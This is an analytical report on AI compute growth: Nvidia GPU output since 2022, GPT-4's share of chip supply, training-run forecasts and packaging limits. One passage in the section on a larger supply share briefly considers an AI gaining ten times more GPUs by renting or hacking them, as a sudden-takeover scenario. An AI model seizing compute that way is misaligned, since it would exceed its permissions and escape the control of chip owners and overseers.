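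A better objection is that spending would not stay flat for two decades. Nesov noted that the largest single projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars. By 2025, the biggest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. Similar growth after 2028 would pay for an $840 billion training system by 2050 and bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. With this change, his estimate came to about 1.55-fold a year, almost the same as the commenter's. But he predicted "wailing and gnashing of teeth" in the early 2030s, followed by faster growth from a lower base.

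The long-run rate could also be too high. One commenter pointed out that better chips require growing research budgets, so chips might nearly stop improving if sales level off. Nesov answered that compute per dollar had kept rising for decades, even though nobody could say in advance what would sustain it. That record is a reasonable starting point for a forecast, but it comes from a period when the chip industry's research spending kept rising.

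The largest uncertainty is whether AI will earn enough to keep spending growing. Nesov estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone brings in about $100 billion a year, on the scale of today's technology giants. AI that could do a sizeable part of human work would draw on a job market worth tens of trillions of dollars, and the limit of about $140 billion per training system would no longer apply. The forecast of a slowdown therefore assumes that AI progress disappoints. Nesov did not particularly expect this, but said he couldn't confidently rule it out. Another commenter expected a shortage of factory capacity around 2028 even with unlimited money, unless AI sped up factory construction.

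### Later forecasts

OpenAI's own spending projections, as the press reported them in 2025, also pointed to a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* converts them into FLOP, and the resulting compute grows at close to its 2018–2025 pace until about 2028 and then more slowly.

The paper goes on to estimate what this would do to AI capabilities, which it measures by "time horizon", the length of software task (in human working time) that an AI completes with a given reliability. In its model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the quality of its algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If both kinds of compute grow at steady rates, the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to the growth rate of compute:

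**growth in time horizon = constant × growth in research and training compute**

Halving the growth of compute therefore also halves the growth of the time horizon. With the constant estimated from OpenAI's past, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. To check the model, the researchers compared models of different sizes from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute roughly as predicted over about four orders of magnitude, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. The researchers did not consider this evidence decisive.

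Both dates are based on a time horizon that doubled every seven months, the average for 2019–2025, so they would come earlier if AI now improves faster. The forecast also assumes there won't be a "software-only singularity", in which AIs rapidly improve their own algorithms without more chips. But the compute projection doesn't depend on the model of capabilities, so even if that model is wrong, it would not follow that compute will keep growing.

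Nesov revised his forecast in mid-2026, in *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*. The revised forecast covers pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and assumes three-month runs at 40% utilisation with 8-bit numbers. Developers publish little about their largest models, so even the figures for past years are inferred from chip counts and power.

| Year of model | Power for the run | Pretraining compute (FLOP) |
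|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ |

In 2025 Nesov wrote that Abilene could train a model with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, and that the systems of 2028 would allow 5 × 10²⁸. The revised figures are about a third and two-fifths of those, respectively. One reason is the delay between building a site and using it. Nesov now treats Abilene as an example of the hardware behind 2027 models, and assumes that 2026 models were trained on about 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.

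The slowdown also comes later in the new series. Compute grows almost fourfold a year from 2023 to 2029, close to the historical trend that Epoch AI reported, and then only about 1.7-fold a year until 2031. The change follows from the power available to each leading AI company. Nesov expects that power to roughly triple in 2027, to 10 gigawatts, and then to reach 17 gigawatts by the end of 2028, 28 by the end of 2029 and 40 by the end of 2030.

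On these figures, the largest run passes 1,000 times GPT-4's compute between 2028 and 2029, six or seven years after GPT-4 was trained. The next thousandfold increase, to about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, would come around 2040 if growth continued at 1.7-fold a year after 2031, and around 2044 if it continued at 1.4-fold.

By autumn 2026, Nesov saw the same pattern in model size. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, he estimated that the largest practical models grew from about 2 trillion parameters in 2025 to 20 trillion in 2026, and would reach 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032, so each tenfold increase would take twice as long as the one before. Model size depends heavily on how much memory chipmakers can connect into one fast system, so it doesn't track GPU production directly. Nesov thought the growth in the year to September 2026 was probably the fastest that language models will ever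 have, but cautioned that a breakthrough in algorithms could overturn any such forecast.

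## How fast GPU output has grown since 2022

Cannell's first claim was that Nvidia and TSMC could not easily raise output by many orders of magnitude, and that even one order of magnitude would take time. Researchers can now check this against more than three years of sales figures, but Nvidia rarely publishes how many GPUs it sells, so they have to work out the number from the company's accounts.

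### From revenue to GPU counts

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it estimates the number of chips Nvidia sells from the datacenter revenue Nvidia reports every quarter. In recent years, 80–85% of that revenue has come from computing hardware rather than networking. Epoch AI takes the computing part, subtracts a few per cent for software and cloud services, and divides the rest among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors about the mix. It then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price.

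For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion in the quarter ending January 2025 from Blackwell, the GPU generation after Hopper, which includes the H100. Epoch AI puts the price of a B200, the main Blackwell GPU at the time, between $33,000 and $42,000. Dividing the revenue by these prices gives between 260,000 and 330,000 GPUs. Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter and reassigns the chips to calendar quarters.

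The count covers only flagship GPUs and the versions Nvidia made for China under US export rules. It leaves out gaming chips and treats sales of lower-grade datacenter GPUs as zero. This is presumably why the 2023 count is only about 1.3 million, far below the reported 3.76 million datacenter GPUs of all kinds.

Most of Epoch AI's 90% ranges for its figures extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, though the ranges for Nvidia are often narrower. Epoch AI estimates 422,000 H100s for the last quarter of 2023, with a range of 356,000 to 501,000.

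Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late 2025 that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China by October of that year. His figures are an independent check on Epoch AI's estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If Huang's figures are exact, Epoch AI's total for Nvidia's computing power up to that date is about 8% too low, which is a small error for a question about factors of ten.

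The estimates for other companies are less reliable. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of the number of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using Amazon's own disclosures, according to its *Changelog*. Two months earlier, it had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% based on new assumptions.

### Nvidia's output by year

The first three rows below are sums of the quarterly figures Epoch AI published in January 2026. The last column adjusts for periods shorter than a year.

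| Year | Flagship GPUs sold | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per GPU | Yearly rate relative to 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (without January) | 0.77 million | 0.27 million | 0.35 | 1 |
| 2023 | 1.29 million | 1.10 million | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| 2024 | 3.84 million | 3.32 million | 0.87 | 11 |
| 2025 | about 4.4 million | 8.9 million | 2.0 | 30 |
| 2026 (February to October) | roughly 5 million | roughly 13 million | – | roughly 60 |

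The January table stops on 26 October, so for the fourth quarter the 2025 row uses a later Epoch AI figure. *The 1 Number That Shows Why Nvidia Is Not Done Growing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that figure as 2,957,362 H100-equivalents. The estimate of about 1.2 million GPUs for that quarter assumes that nearly all of them were Blackwells.

The 2026 row is a cruder estimate from revenue. In the quarter to October 2025, Nvidia had about $51 billion of datacenter revenue and sold about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, or one for every $20,000. From February to October 2026, its datacenter revenue was about $272 billion, which would be 13 million H100-equivalents at the same ratio. The estimate could be too high, because prices of existing GPUs have risen, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA Confirms Vera Rubin Launch In Q3 With Volume Ramp by Q4*. It could also be too low, because newer chips usually give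 more compute per dollar.

### When output reached ten times the 2022 level

Nvidia sold about 73,000 H100-equivalents in an average quarter of 2022. Quarterly sales first passed ten times that in the third quarter of 2024, at 832,000, after falling just short in the second. This date is fairly secure. If every 2022 estimate is at the top of its range and every later one at the bottom, sales still passed the tenfold mark by the end of 2024. If the errors run the other way, they passed it at the start of that year.

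Nvidia sold about 92,000 H100-equivalents in the quarter before Cannell and Habryka's argument. Its quarterly sales reached ten times that in the last quarter of 2024, about a year and a half after the argument. Cannell said an order of magnitude would take time, and it did, but not very much.

A hundredfold increase over 2022 would be 7.3 million H100-equivalents in a quarter. Nvidia reached about 40 times the 2022 level at the end of 2025. It sold about 5.3 million by the revenue method in the quarter to October 2026, or 72 times the 2022 level.

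The main uncertainty is Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, which began shipping that quarter. Rubin brought in $20 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*), but Nvidia did not disclose unit shipments. Total output would have grown a hundredfold only if Rubin provided about three times as much compute per dollar as Nvidia's sales a year earlier. That seems too much to expect, so output had probably not grown a hundredfold by October 2026. At recent growth rates, it would reach that level in early 2027.

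### More GPUs or faster ones

Between 2022 and 2025, the number of GPUs sold per year grew about 5.3-fold, and the average GPU became about 5.7 times as fast. By this count, selling more GPUs accounted for a little less than half of the increase in orders of magnitude.

But "one GPU" changed its meaning along the way. A Hopper GPU contains one processor die, while a Blackwell GPU contains two, joined in a single package. All these dies are close to the largest size that a lithography machine can print, so a Blackwell uses about twice as much processor silicon. In Epoch AI's figures a B200 counts as 2.53 H100s, which means each of its dies is only about 1.26 times as fast as an H100. Separating the two effects gives a different picture of the growth:

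| Source of growth, 2022 to 2025 | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| More GPUs | 5.3 | 0.72 |
| More dies in each GPU | 1.7 | 0.24 |
| Faster dies | 3.3 | 0.52 |
| Lower number precision | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 1.48 |

The first two rows together imply that Nvidia sold about nine times as many dies in 2025 as in 2022. Almost two-thirds of the increase therefore came from producing more silicon, which is close to what Habryka had in mind. Better chips account for only about a third of the increase, though Cannell had stressed that past gains in computing came from them.

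Most of the gain in speed per die came from one change of generation, from the A100 to the H100. Both Nvidia flagships have a single die, and the H100 is about 3.2 times as fast. The B300, which followed the B200 in mid-2025, has more memory but is no faster at 8-bit operations.

These totals exclude gains from lower precision, because the H100-equivalent compares all chips at 8 bits. Developers generally trained on the A100 with 16-bit numbers, because it can multiply 8-bit whole numbers but has no 8-bit floating-point format. Those who moved to 8-bit training on newer chips gained a further factor of about two, so for them Nvidia's yearly output effectively grew about 60-fold from 2022 to 2025, instead of 30-fold.

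GPU counts can also mislead in the other direction. In 2024 a quarter of the GPUs in the table were H20s, which Nvidia had drastically slowed to meet export rules for China. They supplied only about 4% of that year's computing power. The average GPU therefore looks hardly faster in 2024 than in 2023, even though Nvidia had nearly stopped selling A100s.

Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that the number of dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year and that chips would become 44% faster each year. By the same figures, Nvidia sold about 90% more dies in 2025 than in 2024, and the average die was about 40% faster. Total output grew 2.7-fold, towards the upper end of the forecast range of 1.9 to 2.9. Epoch AI also cited forecasts that 1.5 to 2 million H100s would be sold in 2024, but Nvidia sold about 2.7 million H100s and H200s (an H100 with more memory) that year.

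### Cannell's figures for Nvidia's output

Cannell gave two figures for Nvidia's yearly output of high-end GPUs, less than a million and under 100,000, and the first was right. Nvidia sold about 770,000 flagship GPUs in the twelve months to March 2023. Adding up the low ends and the high ends of Epoch AI's ranges gives totals of 600,000 and 990,000. Cannell's second figure was too low by a factor of nearly eight.

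Cannell's count of high-end GPUs has to include A100s, because he used his estimates of output to argue that GPT-4 had taken a noticeable share of it, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on A100s. His estimate would hold if "high-end" meant only the H100, which began shipping in autumn 2022. Nvidia had sold about 95,000 of those by the end of March 2023.

Sales soon exceeded the looser bound. They reached almost exactly a million over the twelve months to September 2023 and totaled 1.3 million for the 2023 calendar year.

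Sales just before Cannell wrote make his caution easier to understand. Quarterly sales of flagship GPUs had fallen from about 226,000 in the second quarter of 2022 to 152,000 in the first quarter of 2023. The computing power sold per quarter still rose by less than a third, but only because H100s were replacing A100s. The surge began in the same quarter as the two men's argument. By the end of 2023, Nvidia was selling nearly five times as much computing power per quarter as at the start.

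### Growth across all AI chips

Nvidia's competitors have also grown quickly. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei sum to about 5.3 million H100-equivalents in 2024, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 million Aschenbrenner assumed. The 2025 total is about 14 million, although the later correction for Amazon would lower it somewhat. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia supplied 65.5% of the computing power and Google supplied most of the rest, with 976,000 H100-equivalents, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of Epoch AI's data.

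Epoch AI has published several growth rates for this market. They differ because they cover different periods and because some measure new sales while others measure all chips installed so far.

| What is measured | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing power of Nvidia's chips | since 2019 | 2.3-fold |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2022 to 2025 | 3.3-fold |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6-fold |
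| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2024 to autumn 2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Total 8-bit computing power of AI chips | year to November 2026 | 2.6-fold |

The 3.3-fold rate, with a 90% range of 2.7 to 4.1, is the most often quoted. Epoch AI describes it as growth in total computing capacity, but obtained it by fitting a trend to quarterly sales. The trend starts in 2022, when sales were flat, and includes the 2023 jump. For the period after that jump, Epoch AI finds 2.5-fold growth and some signs of a further slowdown. This further slowdown is not statistically significant and may just be a lull between Blackwell and Rubin.

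Sales in a single quarter are a poor guide to the trend because they jump when a new generation of chips arrives. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments were roughly level from the end of 2025 until they doubled in the third quarter of 2026.

Nvidia's most recent accounts show no slowdown in revenue. It reported datacenter revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 110% more than a year before and nearly as much as the $115.3 billion it made from datacenters in its entire 2025 fiscal year, which ended in January 2025. It expects total revenue, including gaming and other products, to rise from $115.8 billion to about $130 billion in the following quarter (Blackwood 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*).

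Nvidia has also made large supply commitments, which are promises to buy parts and manufacturing capacity. These reached $390 billion in November 2026. With commitments to customers, the total was $540 billion, according to Shilov. At a gross margin of about 75%, the products Nvidia sold in the October quarter cost it about $29 billion. The supply commitments would cover more than three years of costs at that rate, so Nvidia must be planning for much higher output. However, suppliers still have to build the factories and deliver the orders.

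Nvidia's forecast for its 2028 fiscal year, which begins in early 2027, gives a better idea of how much supply can grow. In August 2026, Nvidia (2026) expected revenue to grow by about 70% and called this "a supply-constrained outlook". Customers' forecasts pointed to a doubling, according to SiliconANGLE's *Five thoughts on Nvidia's quarter* (2026). Nvidia raised its forecast in November, but Shilov reports that rising costs led it to change its pricing for fiscal 2028, so some of the extra revenue may come from higher prices.

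If revenue grows by 70% and compute per dollar of chip improves at its usual 32% a year, output in H100-equivalents would grow about 2.2-fold. That would be slower than the 2.5-fold growth since 2024, even though customers want more chips than Nvidia can supply.

### What the same growth would yield by 2030

At the end of 2025, Nvidia's quarterly output was about 40 times its 2022 level, so it had to grow another 25-fold to reach a thousandfold increase. That would take until mid-2028 at 3.3-fold growth a year, mid-2029 at 2.5-fold, and late 2029 at 2.2-fold. If any of these rates lasted, Nvidia alone would achieve "many" orders of magnitude within about seven years of 2022, and Habryka would be right well within the "next few decades" he had in mind.

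The calculation doesn't show whether the rate can last. A thousand times the 2022 level is 73 million H100-equivalents a quarter. If Nvidia reached that level in mid-2029 and compute per dollar improved by 32% a year until then, its customers would have to spend about $560 billion a quarter on its datacenter products, or more than $2 trillion a year. That is about five times the rate in the autumn of 2026, and it excludes buildings, power and other companies' chips. Epoch AI notes that spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that producing compute faster would require dramatic economic changes.

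Some of the past growth will also be hard to repeat. Nvidia's H100 was three times as fast as the A100, but Blackwell improved each die by only about a quarter. Putting two dies in a package doubled the speed of a GPU without improving the dies, and every further doubling of that kind needs twice as many dies from TSMC. If dies keep improving by only about a quarter per generation, and generations arrive every two years, 2.5-fold annual growth would require the number of dies to more than double every year. Nvidia managed that on average between 2022 and 2025, but it started from less than a million dies a year and was selling almost eight million by 2025.

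## How much of the GPU supply a training run takes

In the comments under *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, Cannell said GPT-4 had used a "noticeable fraction" of Nvidia's flagship GPU output, but he didn't say how large that fraction was. The smaller it was, the more later training runs could grow without any increase in production.

### GPT-4's hardware

OpenAI has said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, but not what hardware it used. The usual estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, which published Patel and Wong's *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (July 2023), based on information "from many sources". The hardware details were paywalled, but according to a public repost, *GPT-4 Tokens*, about 25,000 A100s ran for 90 to 100 days at 32% to 36% utilisation, for a total of 2.15 × 10²⁵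 FLOP. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* also uses 25,000 A100s and credits SemiAnalysis, JP Morgan and others. The figure is common partly because people repeat SemiAnalysis, so its popularity is weak evidence that it is right.

An A100 has a peak of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. A run of 95 days lasts about 8.2 million seconds, so at 33% utilisation:

**25,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 8.2 × 10⁶ × 0.33 ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

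The result agrees with the published total, but this is weak evidence that the numbers are right, because someone may well have calculated the utilisation from the other figures. Dividing 2.15 × 10²⁵ by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives a utilisation of 35% over 90 days and 32% over 100 days, almost exactly the range in the repost.

SemiAnalysis's later *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024) gives the same training compute and duration but a smaller cluster of about 20,000 A100s. Utilisation would then have been 40% to 44%, close to the 40% it reports for large 16-bit runs on H100s. The repost attributes the lower utilisation in the earlier estimate to frequent failures, after which OpenAI had to restart from a saved copy of the model. Both estimates are plausible. A figure of 10,000 A100s also circulates, but at 40% utilisation that many would have needed more than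 six months.

### GPT-4's share of Nvidia's output

The table compares both versions of the cluster with Epoch AI's sales estimates, which begin in February 2022, and with Cannell's own figures for Nvidia's output.

| Compared with | Amount | Share with 25,000 A100s | Share with 20,000 A100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100s sold in 2022 | 702,000 | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| All Nvidia flagship GPUs sold in 2022 | 769,000 | 3.3% | 2.6% |
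| Computing power of those GPUs | 269,000 H100-equivalents | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| A100s sold from April to June 2022 | 226,000 | 11% | 8.8% |
| One year of work by the A100s sold in 2022 | 702,000 chip-years | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Cannell's looser figure | under 1 million a year | over 2.5% | over 2% |
| Cannell's tighter figure | under 100,000 a year | over 25% | over 20% |

In a year, the A100s that Nvidia sold in 2022 could have completed about 108 runs like GPT-4's, so one run took under 1% of their chip-time. The share is this small because the run occupied its GPUs for only about a quarter of a year, after which OpenAI could use them for something else. But a developer needs all the chips at once, so chip-time makes a run look easier to supply than it is. Counting chips is a better way to estimate how much larger a single run could have been. Nvidia sold enough A100s that year for about 28 clusters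 the size of GPT-4's.

GPT-4's training run ended in August, so it must have started around May. Nvidia sold about two-thirds of the A100s in the 2022 count after that, so OpenAI can't have trained GPT-4 on those. Sales in the year before the run would be a better comparison, but Epoch AI's data doesn't go back that far. If Nvidia sold half as many A100s in that year as in 2022, GPT-4's share would be about 7%. If the whole cluster came from a single quarter's production, it took about a tenth of that quarter's A100s. Some of the chips could also have been older, which would reduce the share taken from any one year.

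The sales figures are uncertain too. Epoch AI's ranges add up to between 540,000 and 910,000 A100s sold in 2022. Given the two estimates of the cluster's size, GPT-4's share of the year's A100s was between 2.2% and 4.6%.

So Cannell was right if 3% counts as "noticeable", and a few per cent is a lot for one model. But he also gave a tighter figure for Nvidia's output, below 100,000 GPUs a year. GPT-4's cluster, which he put at about 30,000 GPUs, would have taken at least 30% of that, and a run ten times larger would have needed three years of production. Such a run would actually have needed about 250,000 A100s, roughly what Nvidia sold in three and a half months.

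### Larger runs since GPT-4

For about two years after GPT-4, developers did not make their largest training runs much bigger. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that nobody had yet massively increased the compute for a single model. Google's Gemini Ultra, Nvidia's Nemotron 340B and Meta's Llama 3 405B each used a similar amount of compute to GPT-4 or somewhat more. OpenAI had more compute by then, but mostly used it for smaller models that were cheaper to run, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

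Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter Llama on about 16,000 H100s for a little over two months. At 40% utilisation that gives about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly twice GPT-4's total. Nvidia's output had grown about sevenfold since GPT-4, so the run used less than 1% of it.

In September 2024, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2024) reported that the leading training clusters had reached 100,000 GPUs, with clusters of more than 300,000 planned for 2025. xAI's Colossus in Memphis was one of the first to reach 100,000. Patel and Nishball calculated that 100,000 H100s could repeat GPT-4's training in four days with 8-bit numbers, or complete a run of about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days.

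By mid-2025, xAI had about 230,000 GPUs for training its Grok models, including 30,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, according to Tom's Hardware. If each GB200 is as fast as a B200, the total is about 276,000 H100-equivalents. It isn't clear how many of these GPUs xAI used for Grok 4, so the table treats the whole cluster as an upper limit. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have taken 200,000 H100s about ten weeks at 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers.

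For the leading models of 2026, the table uses Nesov's estimate of about 200,000 H100s. It compares each run with about a year of Nvidia's output up to the time of training, except for GPT-4, which it compares with the 2022 total because the sales data allows only that.

| Run | Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Nvidia's output (H100-equivalents) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 7,900 | 0.27 million (2022) | 2.9% |
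| Llama 3.1 405B, 2024 | 16,000 | 2.0 million (year to June 2024) | 0.8% |
| A run on 100,000 H100s, late 2024 | 100,000 | 3.3 million (2024) | 3.0% |
| Grok 4, 2025 | up to 276,000 | 5.7 million (year to June 2025) | up to 4.9% |
| Leading models of 2026 | 200,000 | 8.9 million (2025) | 2.2% |

The share of the GPU supply used by the largest training runs fell after GPT-4, recovered, and has shown no clear trend since. Grok 4 took about 23 times GPT-4's training compute, while Nvidia's yearly output grew about 20-fold between the two runs, so nearly all the growth came from the larger supply of chips. But the forecasts for 2030 assume that the largest runs will take a growing share. One has the share growing 1.5-fold a year, which would have more than tripled it in these three years. Developers could have done larger runs in secret, but on the public evidence, most of the forecast growth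 in share has not happened yet.

Electricity use gives a rough check on these shares. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts Colossus at 350 megawatts and all the Nvidia AI chips installed by the end of 2024 at slightly more than 10 gigawatts, so Colossus would be a little under 3.5% of the total. This should be lower than its share of a single year's output, because the total covers chips from several years. The percentage is also slightly too high, because Colossus includes chips from 2025, which the total leaves out.

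Developers now have sites that could handle larger training runs. Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized runs in the 90 to 100 days that GPT-4 took, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Its capacity is equivalent to about 550,000 H100s, or 6% of Nvidia's output in 2025. Lee expected xAI's Colossus 2 to have more than double that capacity by the end of 2026, which would again be about 6% of Nvidia's output that year.

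By the end of 2027, Microsoft's Wisconsin site should be able to do more than 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month, which would take about 5.5 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia's output grows 2.2-fold in 2027, to around 40 million H100-equivalents, the site would hold about 14% of a year's production. A single run on the whole site would then take several times the share of annual production that GPT-4 took. But Lee points out that larger datacenters also let developers run more experiments, so the whole site may never work on one model.

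### What else developers use their chips for

A training run's share of the world's chips is the developer's share of those chips multiplied by the fraction of them that the developer uses for the run. Leaked financial figures allow a rough estimate of that fraction for GPT-4. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022. The final run used 25,000 A100s for 95 days, which cost about $57 million at the price Aschenbrenner assumes, about $1 an hour for each A100. That is about 14% of the budget. The run's share of compute would be slightly higher, since the budget included some data.

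Much of the GPU supply that a training run doesn't use goes to research. Aschenbrenner says a developer needs its cluster for much more than the main run, including failed runs, other models and the smaller experiments that show whether a design will work. He therefore prices the GPT-4 cluster at about $500 million, although renting it for three months would have cost much less.

Meta used an even smaller fraction of its chips to train one model. Aschenbrenner reports that Meta bought 350,000 H100s, and the largest Llama model used about 16,000, or less than 5%. This figure understates the share of available chips that Meta used, because many of the 350,000 probably arrived after the run had started.

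The other main use of GPUs is inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Patel and Wong argued in 2023 that inference costs several times as much as training, and called it the real "brick wall" for scaling. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's assumption that the best-supplied developer would use about 80% of its chips for training.

But that percentage depends on how fast training grows and how heavily people use the models:

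**training share = growth in training ÷ (growth in training + serving compute relative to last year's training)**

Epoch AI assumed that training compute grows fourfold a year and that serving takes as much compute as last year's training did, which gives training a share of 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. If serving instead takes three times as much compute as last year's training did, which is closer to what Patel and Wong describe, the training share falls to 57%. If training compute also grows only 1.7-fold a year, as Nesov expects after 2029, the share falls to 36%. These shares cover all training, so the largest run gets less.

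Nesov's power forecasts also imply that the largest pretraining run would draw about 10% of a leading company's power in 2027 and about 18% from 2028 to 2030. These ratios are rough, since developers train a model some time before the end of the year and may use a lot of compute for later stages of training. But they are similar to the 14% for GPT-4, despite the enormous growth in hardware.

Other companies own most of the chips a developer might want. Epoch AI estimates that Google alone probably held about a third of the world's supply at the start of 2024. Meta's 350,000 H100s were about a tenth of all the H100s and H200s Nvidia had sold by the end of that year. Epoch AI's sales database doesn't directly show how concentrated ownership is, because it lists chips by designer rather than owner.

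A few companies therefore hold large parts of the supply, but they are competing for more. In 2025, Elon Musk said that xAI was aiming for 50 million H100-equivalents within five years. The major chip designers together sold about 14 million in 2025, so xAI's goal equals about three and a half years of their sales at that rate. OpenAI had just announced plans for infrastructure to power two million GPUs, nearly half the number of flagship GPUs Nvidia sold in 2025.

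### Growth from a larger share

If the largest training run raised its share of a year's chips from 3% to 30%, it would gain an order of magnitude of compute without new factories. This is much faster than waiting for production to grow, because the chips already exist. It can happen only once, because another tenfold increase would require three years' worth of chips at the same production rate. Using every chip from one year would add only another factor of 3.3.

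Getting to 30% would also be difficult for one company. Suppose a developer owns 15% of the year's chips and gives a fifth of them, or 3% of the supply, to its largest run. The developer could make the run five times as large if it stopped all its other work, including serving paying customers. To reach 30%, it would also have to double its share of the chips, leaving fewer for other buyers. A company with a third of the supply could reach 30% with its own chips, but would have only about a tenth of them left for other work.

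The chips would be busy for only a few months, however, so a developer could in principle rent them or interrupt its other work for that long. In 2023, Cannell thought it largely unrealistic for an AI to get ten times more GPUs by renting or hacking them. GPT-4's 3% share shows that enough hardware for this existed, at least if the supply includes chips that were already in use. Getting control of it was difficult because the chips belonged to many owners and sat in different datacenters. Taking over existing chips matters for the sudden scenarios Cannell was arguing against, because it could add compute much faster than building new ones.

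The forecasts differ in how much of their growth over several years comes from training runs taking a larger share of the GPU supply. Aschenbrenner's largest cluster would take 1% to 2% of the AI chips shipped in 2024 and 10% of those shipped in 2028. His forecast for 2030 is that "many hundreds of millions" of H100-equivalents will ship, and if that means 500 million, the cluster would take 20% of them. He expects the cluster to grow by three orders of magnitude between 2024 and 2030, and at least one of those comes from taking a larger share.

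*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) makes a more modest projection. If existing trends continue, the leading system in June 2030 will need two million AI chips, which the study concludes chip production can probably supply. Nvidia sold about 4.4 million flagship GPUs in 2025. If sales grow 30% a year, they will reach about 13 million in 2029, and the system will need 16% of them. If sales double every year, they will reach 70 million, and the system will need less than 3%, about the same share as GPT-4 used. So how much of the one-time gain developers have to use by 2030 depends mostly on how fast the factories can expand.

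## What limits chip output: packaging, memory, wafers and lithography

Four inputs mainly limit how fast AI chip output can grow: packaging, memory, processor wafers and EUV machines. Since 2023 the tightest shortage has moved from one input to another, and it is moving towards those whose supply takes longest to expand.

### Packaging

In CoWoS (Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate), TSMC mounts processor dies and memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon whose dense wiring carries data between them. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' estimates. The last column below shows what Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed.

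| End of year | Estimated capacity (wafers a month) | Assumed in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | 15,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 35,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 56,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 (expected) | 90,000 |

Capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, and by the end of 2025 it was about 25% above the forecast. Press reports from mid-2026 put it higher, at 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month for 2026 and at least 200,000 in 2027, but TSMC has published nothing that confirms these figures.

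To convert wafers into GPUs, Epoch AI uses a simple relation:

**GPUs = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × share of packages that work**

A Blackwell GPU has two processor dies, each close to the maximum printable size of 26 by 33 mm, and eight memory stacks of about 11 by 11 mm. Together, the dies and stacks need an interposer of roughly 52 by 55 mm. At most about 17 of these rectangles fit on a round 300 mm wafer, so 16 is a reasonable guess with gaps between them. If 94% of the packages work, a wafer yields 15 GPUs.

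Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used about 377,000 packaging wafers in 2025, or 59% of the supply. At 15 Blackwells per wafer, that would be enough for 5.7 million. Nvidia sold about 4.4 million flagship GPUs that year. It also had around 700,000 unsold H200s and 600,000 to 700,000 H20s that it could not export to China. These add up to about 5.7 to 5.8 million GPUs, but the close match is partly luck, because H20s and H200s have smaller packages and Nvidia was also holding unfinished Blackwells.

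By the same arithmetic, 100,000 wafers a month would give Nvidia about 10.6 million Blackwell-sized GPUs a year if it kept its 59% share. That is about 27 million H100-equivalents, three times what it sold in 2025.

Future wafers will yield fewer GPUs, because packages are getting larger. TSMC already mass-produces packages with five times the area that a lithography machine can print in one exposure and is developing versions with nine and 14 times that area, according to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report on the company's October 2026 earnings call. The largest would cover about 12,000 square millimetres, so a wafer could hold at most five. Each would contain many more dies than a Blackwell, so computing power per wafer would fall much less than the number of packages.

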